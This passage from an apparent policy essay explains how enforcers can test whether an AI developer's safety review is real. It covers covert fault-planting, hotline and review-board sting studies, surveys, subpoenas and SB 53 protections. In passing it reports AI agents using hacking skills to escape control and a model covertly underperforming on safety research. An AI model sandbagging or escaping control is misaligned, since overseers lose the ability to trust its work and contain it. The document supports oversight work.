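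The headlines exaggerate how much the two accounts conflict. In both, senior staff within existing teams lead the work on separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost their job. The accounts differ over whether a preparedness team still exists alongside or above those staff. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI implies in its reply that Jain does.

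This is a weak sign by itself, since the reason may be that specialists can assess a model better when they work closely with the people who build its safeguards. Meta's cuts to its risk organisation were a clearer warning, because the company said it needed fewer people in some roles. At OpenAI, the worry is risks that span several subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape control, as happened in July. If each specialist assesses one part, someone still has to assess the combination and be able to object to a launch because of it.

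Outsiders could check every few months whether OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness and who holds the post, because the company's newer framework names that person among those who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's safety reports might also show whether anyone assesses the risks in combination. A departure is stronger evidence of a weakened review if the post then stays empty or the replacement reports to someone more junior. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced days before the Hugging Face attack that he was leaving, but a single departure has too many possible explanations to be strong evidence about the review.

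### Which signs are hardest to fake

A sign that a review works is more convincing the harder it would be to produce for a company whose review doesn't affect decisions. The signs below run from hardest to easiest to produce, in an order based on judgement rather than measurement.

1. **A delay or halt that costs the company money.** The company has to give up revenue or fall behind a rival. Confirmation from outside, or testimony in court, makes the delay harder to invent. OpenAI's pause and the committee's two delays belong here, but nobody outside knows how much the two delays cost.
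2. **A change to the product that outsiders can test**, such as a safeguard that blocks requests the previous model answered. The company has to build it, and users may complain about it.
3. **A stricter promise that an authority can enforce.** Changing "may" to "will" takes a minute, but it exposes the company to penalties for as long as the promise stands.
4. **More reviewers, or more senior ones.** Salaries cost money, although a large developer can easily afford them, and an impressive title doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch.
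5. **A detailed assessment completed before launch.** A company can produce one quickly with its own models, but it can't easily backdate a copy that someone else has already saved.
6. **Policies, counts of completed reviews and statements about safety.** These cost almost nothing, and executives can keep talking about compliance while violations return.

The order is less useful for judging what is missing. A company may have no costly delay on record because none of its releases needed one, but it has little excuse for omitting a document that it promised and could produce in an afternoon. OpenAI could have published Astra's loss-of-control tier in one line. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI should have held the model back, but the Attorney General can ask which tier the reviewers assigned and on what date.

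## Testing a review directly and obtaining evidence from inside

Public records may not show which risk tier a company's reviewers assigned to a model, or whether anyone would have listened if the reviewers had objected. To find out, an examiner or enforcer can test the review, question the people who work in it, or use legal powers to obtain documents. Journalists and researchers can do a little of this, but submitting an invented proposal or demanding a company's internal messages requires legal authority.

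### Test messages to corporate hotlines

One way to learn whether a hotline works is to use it, since the number of calls it receives is weak evidence of that. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large American companies this way. Listed companies must give employees an anonymous way to report accounting concerns, but auditors don't normally check that it works.

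An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method in more detail. Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies from the 685 in two stock indices and sent them four questions over two months, in random order. One was whether a city council member could use the company's car park for his child's school, which might look like a bribe if he later voted on the company's building plans. The others concerned a request to hold back invoices, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to the staff who had been drinking with the client. Experienced compliance officers thought the first drafts were too precise and too neatly formatted to pass as real reports, so Soltes made them more casual.

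Soltes also called the telephone lines and followed the web links. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected number, a link to the wrong page or an email address that bounced. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered said it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

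When the messages got through, about 90 percent of companies replied within two weeks, which is good evidence that hotlines aren't only for show. But the replies weren't always sound. On the car park question, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

Companies with a recent criminal conviction were somewhat more likely to have an obstacle, even though a conviction normally leads to a review of the compliance programme, often with a monitor. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it disappears when only completely broken channels count as obstacles.

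The study could not show what companies did after they replied. Lawyers at Soltes's university worried about liability for misleading the companies, so the messages asked about conduct that had not yet happened, and Soltes did not answer follow-up questions. A company might handle a real accusation differently. An audit manager whom Soltes quotes said that at least seven hotline calls at the security company ADT pointed to the same theft scheme over two years before anyone investigated properly. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

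One round of tests also can't show decline. Soltes thinks it plausible that many hotlines worked at first and broke because nobody maintained them. Detecting such a decline, in a hotline or a safety review, would require repeating the test over several years.

### Undercover tests of research review boards

Institutional review boards are more like AI safety reviews than hotlines are. These panels review research on human subjects and can approve it, reject it or require changes. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that had criticised NASA's safety organisation in 1990, tested three commercial boards with a fake study.

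Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators had invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery, then submitted a proposed study of the device to three boards. The device matched several official examples of "significant risk" products. Two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had not checked a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, though a search of the agency's online database would have exposed it.

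The investigators had picked boards with relatively light paperwork, so we can't infer from one failure in three how often boards fail in general. But because two of the boards spotted the problems, the third can't argue that no reasonable reviewer would have done so.

The GAO also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company then asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. This supports the earlier worry about letting a company choose its own examiner, though the evidence comes from only one company.

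Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake study, discovered the deception on 6 March 2009 and said the submission had broken federal and state law, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. A commentary in Applied Clinical Trials accused the GAO of fraud and of forging a Virginia medical licence. In April, Coast announced that it would close (Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*).

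An order that imposes a safety review should therefore explicitly authorise covert tests and specify which documents the examiner may fake. It should also limit the consequences of one bad result, because a company that could lose its business over a single test will focus on spotting tests. After an operation, the GAO briefs officials at the organisation it tested and, if necessary, suggests remedies. Someone still has to check that the organisation carries them out. HSToday reported that when the GAO observed 26 covert tests of airport security, it found that the process for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked.

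### Planting faults in an AI company's review

An examiner with permission could do something similar at an AI developer by submitting 10 proposals with known faults among the real ones. The proposals might be to release a model, change a safeguard or restart a test. Suppose a working review catches each fault with probability 0.8, a hollow review catches each with probability 0.3, and the company passes if it catches at least 6.

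If a review catches each fault independently with probability *p*, its chance of catching exactly *k* of the 10 is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* proposals from 10. Adding the results for *k* = 6 to 10 gives the chance of passing. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for 20 proposals and a pass mark of 12.

| Chance of catching each fault | Passes with 10 proposals | Passes with 20 proposals |
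|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (working review) | 97% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 60% |
| 0.3 (hollow review) | 5% | 0.5% |

If the examiner initially thought the review was equally likely to be working or hollow, a pass on 10 proposals would raise the probability that it works to about 95 percent. But a mediocre review could easily pass or fail, and doubling the number of proposals would hardly change that.

The calculation assumes that the faults are equally hard to catch and that the chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether another was caught. Ten versions of the same trick would be little better than one test. The examiner also has to define "catch" in advance. It should count as a catch only if a reviewer identifies the planted fault and the company holds or changes the proposal because of it. If a reviewer writes a perceptive comment and managers approve the proposal anyway, that counts as a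 miss. Some of the planted proposals should be sound, because reviewers who object to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 are illustrative, and the real ones depend on how hard the faults are to find. An examiner could first give the proposals to experienced reviewers who don't work for the company. If these reviewers catch only half the faults, a pass mark of 6 is too high.

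Realistic faults can come from past failures. A proposal might rely on a safety test of an earlier version of the model, or describe a safeguard that works in English but not in other languages. It might falsely claim that another team has approved the model, which a reviewer could discover with one message to that team. It might also be a plan to restart a hacking test after an unexplained server crash, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

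Reviewers at an AI developer may recognise the tests. They often know the product teams, so a proposal from a stranger about a model nobody has heard of would stand out. If the reviewers in a hollow review recognised 4 of the 10 proposals and took special care over them, the review's chance of passing would rise from 5 to 58 percent. The examiner can reduce this risk by altering one detail in a genuine proposal, getting a real product team to submit it, and spreading the tests over a year. Afterwards, the examiner should ask the reviewers which proposals they suspected. The product team has to keep the test secret and must withdraw the proposal as soon as the reviewers decide, so that nobody acts on a mistaken approval.

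### When software does the reviewing

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Meta planned to automate most of its product risk assessments. As software takes over this work, examiners lose some of their best evidence, because there may be no reviewer to interview or to resign in protest.

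An automated reviewer may also do poor work and still produce reports that look complete. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and a model that reviews releases could do the same.

Software is also much cheaper to test. With 10 planted faults, an observed catch rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. With 1,000 sufficiently varied faults, the margin is about 2.5 points. The examiner can also submit the same questionnaire twice with one detail changed, such as the age of a feature's users from 25 to 12, and see whether the decision changes. The company should repeat all these tests after every update to the reviewing model.

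Some of the tests should also check whether the people who receive the software's warnings act on them. An automated reviewer could flag every planted fault and still have no effect if the launch team routinely dismisses its alerts.

### What employees reveal and what deters them

Employees can explain things that a test can't show, such as why a manager refused a delay. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19 percent of them, more than industry regulators (16 percent), the media (14 percent), auditors (14 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6 percent). People with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35 percent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

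These figures are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they don't show how often an employee who knows about wrongdoing reports it. Many may keep quiet, since employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", according to a later version of the study quoted in Business Ethics (2010). The main exception was employees who could sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits.

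Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI safety reviews, because a hollow review may not cost the government any money that a lawsuit could recover. The reward could instead be a share of the fine, but 30 percent of California's $1 million maximum is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year.

Tips seem to help uncover fraud sooner. Soltes cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that frauds discovered through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. The tips may not explain the difference, since frauds that produce tips may be easier to notice. Soltes also reports that 83 percent of people who took allegations to the Securities and Exchange Commission's hotline had already raised them inside their company. An examiner should therefore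 ask for existing internal complaints as well as wait for new ones.

Companies can discourage reports without banning them. In Soltes's sample, 13 percent of companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and those with more regulatory violations were more likely to do so. Research described in the Journal of Accountancy found that some programmes meant to encourage fraud reports made employees less willing to report.

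#### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

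Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to each person who files one, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed, which could give outsiders an early sign of trouble.

The Act's protections don't cover contractors or engineers whose jobs don't involve these risks, and they don't cover talking to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law. The biggest gap is that a company may follow its framework exactly even though its review is hollow, so a reviewer who thinks nobody listens any more might be unable to point to a violation or a specific danger. An order can fill this gap by protecting anyone who talks to the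 outside examiner about how the review works, whether or not they allege a breach.

#### Surveys and exit interviews

An examiner can survey every reviewer confidentially instead of waiting for someone to take the risk of reporting. Because everyone is asked, no one stands out by answering. The examiner should run the survey and keep the individual answers, since employees may not trust a promise of confidentiality from the managers they are criticising.

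Questions about recent events are harder to answer with a slogan than questions about "safety culture". The survey could ask how many working days the reviewer had for the last release, whether they saw the raw test results, what they objected to, who responded, and what changed. Asking the product teams the same questions would help check the reviewers' answers. If the reviewers say they changed six of the last ten releases and the product teams remember only one, the examiner should look at the records of all ten.

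The main difficulty is that safety teams are small. In a team of eight, a description of one disputed launch may identify the person who wrote it. The examiner could publish only combined figures for larger groups and use the detailed answers to choose which decisions to inspect. The examiner also needs to interpret a low response rate carefully, because the people who are most afraid may be the least likely to reply.

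Exit interviews can reach people who have less to fear from their former managers. The examiner should contact every departing reviewer, including those who leave on good terms, and offer a second conversation about six months later, when they may have a new job and speak more freely. People who leave are probably more critical than those who stay, so the examiner can't treat their answers as representative of the whole team. The order should state that no confidentiality or severance agreement prevents these conversations. It should also forbid rules like the one in Apollo's pilot that restricts contact with employees OpenAI hasn't approved.

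### Compelling a company to produce evidence

Legal powers matter most when the company won't cooperate. An investigative subpoena lets an authority demand documents before it sues. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena with precise definitions. To "identify" a meeting, for example, OpenAI would have to give its date, time, location and medium, and name everyone who took part. These details would help an investigator work out who decided to restart a test and whom to question about it.

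The subpoena also asked for all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such a broad request reduces the chance that the state will miss something, but it gives the company more to search and dispute. A first request for the assessments, minutes and messages about three named decisions would probably produce useful evidence sooner.

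Even an initial answer to a subpoena can take months. Alabama issued its subpoena in August 2026. In mid-September Katherine Robertson, who was leading the investigation, said that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson was also running for attorney general, so she had a political reason to sound tough, and a few weeks isn't long for a large document search. But California made a similar complaint about its own subpoenas in November.

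If a company objects to a subpoena, the authority usually has to negotiate or ask a judge to enforce it. The company can withhold confidential legal advice and ask for protection of trade secrets. The authority should then request a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects. The list may show, for example, that the company wrote a risk assessment two days after the launch, although it won't show what the assessment concluded.

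A lawsuit can lead to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer written questions. Discovery is usually more thorough than a subpoena response, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses to comply. But it often takes a year or more, and the company can try to get the case dismissed first. Discovery also covers only what is relevant to the claims, so a plaintiff suing over escaped agents may not get the files on ordinary releases. Much of the material stays confidential unless someone uses it in open court.

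Testimony under oath, like Zico Kolter's about the two delays at OpenAI, can fill gaps in the documents because witnesses can describe conversations that nobody wrote down. But witnesses forget things, lawyers prepare them, and they rarely volunteer what they aren't asked about. An investigator should therefore read the documents before the interview whenever possible.

### Which method to use first

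An enforcer can usually start with the cheapest method and go further only if the answers are missing or don't fit together.

1. **Ask openly.** Request the dates and outcomes of a few named reviews. Someone who has found a genuine fault in a model can also report it through the company's public channel and record what happens, which involves no deception.
2. **Talk to former reviewers, then survey the current ones.** This takes weeks and may show which decisions deserve attention.
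3. **Plant faults in the review.** This needs authority, technical help and several months, but shows how the review behaves when nobody is preparing for an inspection.
4. **Issue a subpoena about particular decisions.** By now the enforcer should know which meetings and messages to ask for.
5. **Sue, and use discovery and testimony.** This costs the most and puts the company's managers and lawyers on the defensive.

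Some circumstances justify a different order. If the company automatically deletes its messages after a few weeks, the enforcer should demand on the first day that it preserve them. If a dangerous test is still running, the enforcer should go straight to court. Covert tests should normally finish before any subpoena is sent, because a demand for documents alerts the company. Coast IRB's chief executive began checking the fake company only after a congressional committee had asked for its records, according to Applied Clinical Trials.
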